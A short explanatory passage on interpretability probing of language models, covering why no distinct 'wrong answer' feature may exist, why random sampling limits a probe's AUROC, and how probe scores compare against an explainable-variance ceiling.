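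Wrong answers may also lack a common feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a concentrated feature for refusals but none for confident wrong answers. The paper suggests that the model produces a wrong answer through its ordinary answering process when a fact is missing. This is a reason not to expect a distinct "wrong answer" direction, though correctness could still be detectable if the presence of the fact produces a signal that wrong answers lack.

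Even a perfect probe can have a low score if the activations don't determine the outcome. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and has a 60% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 40% chance on each of the others. A probe that outputs these probabilities exactly has an AUROC of only 0.60. The remaining variation in correctness comes from random sampling that happens after the researcher reads the activation.

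Garg measured the largest share of variance in a target that any method could explain from the input, using transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. After a change in the data, this limit fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Relative to a baseline that used only part of the input, the probe recovered 78% of the available improvement before the change and 82% after it, so its lower score doesn't show that the representation got worse.
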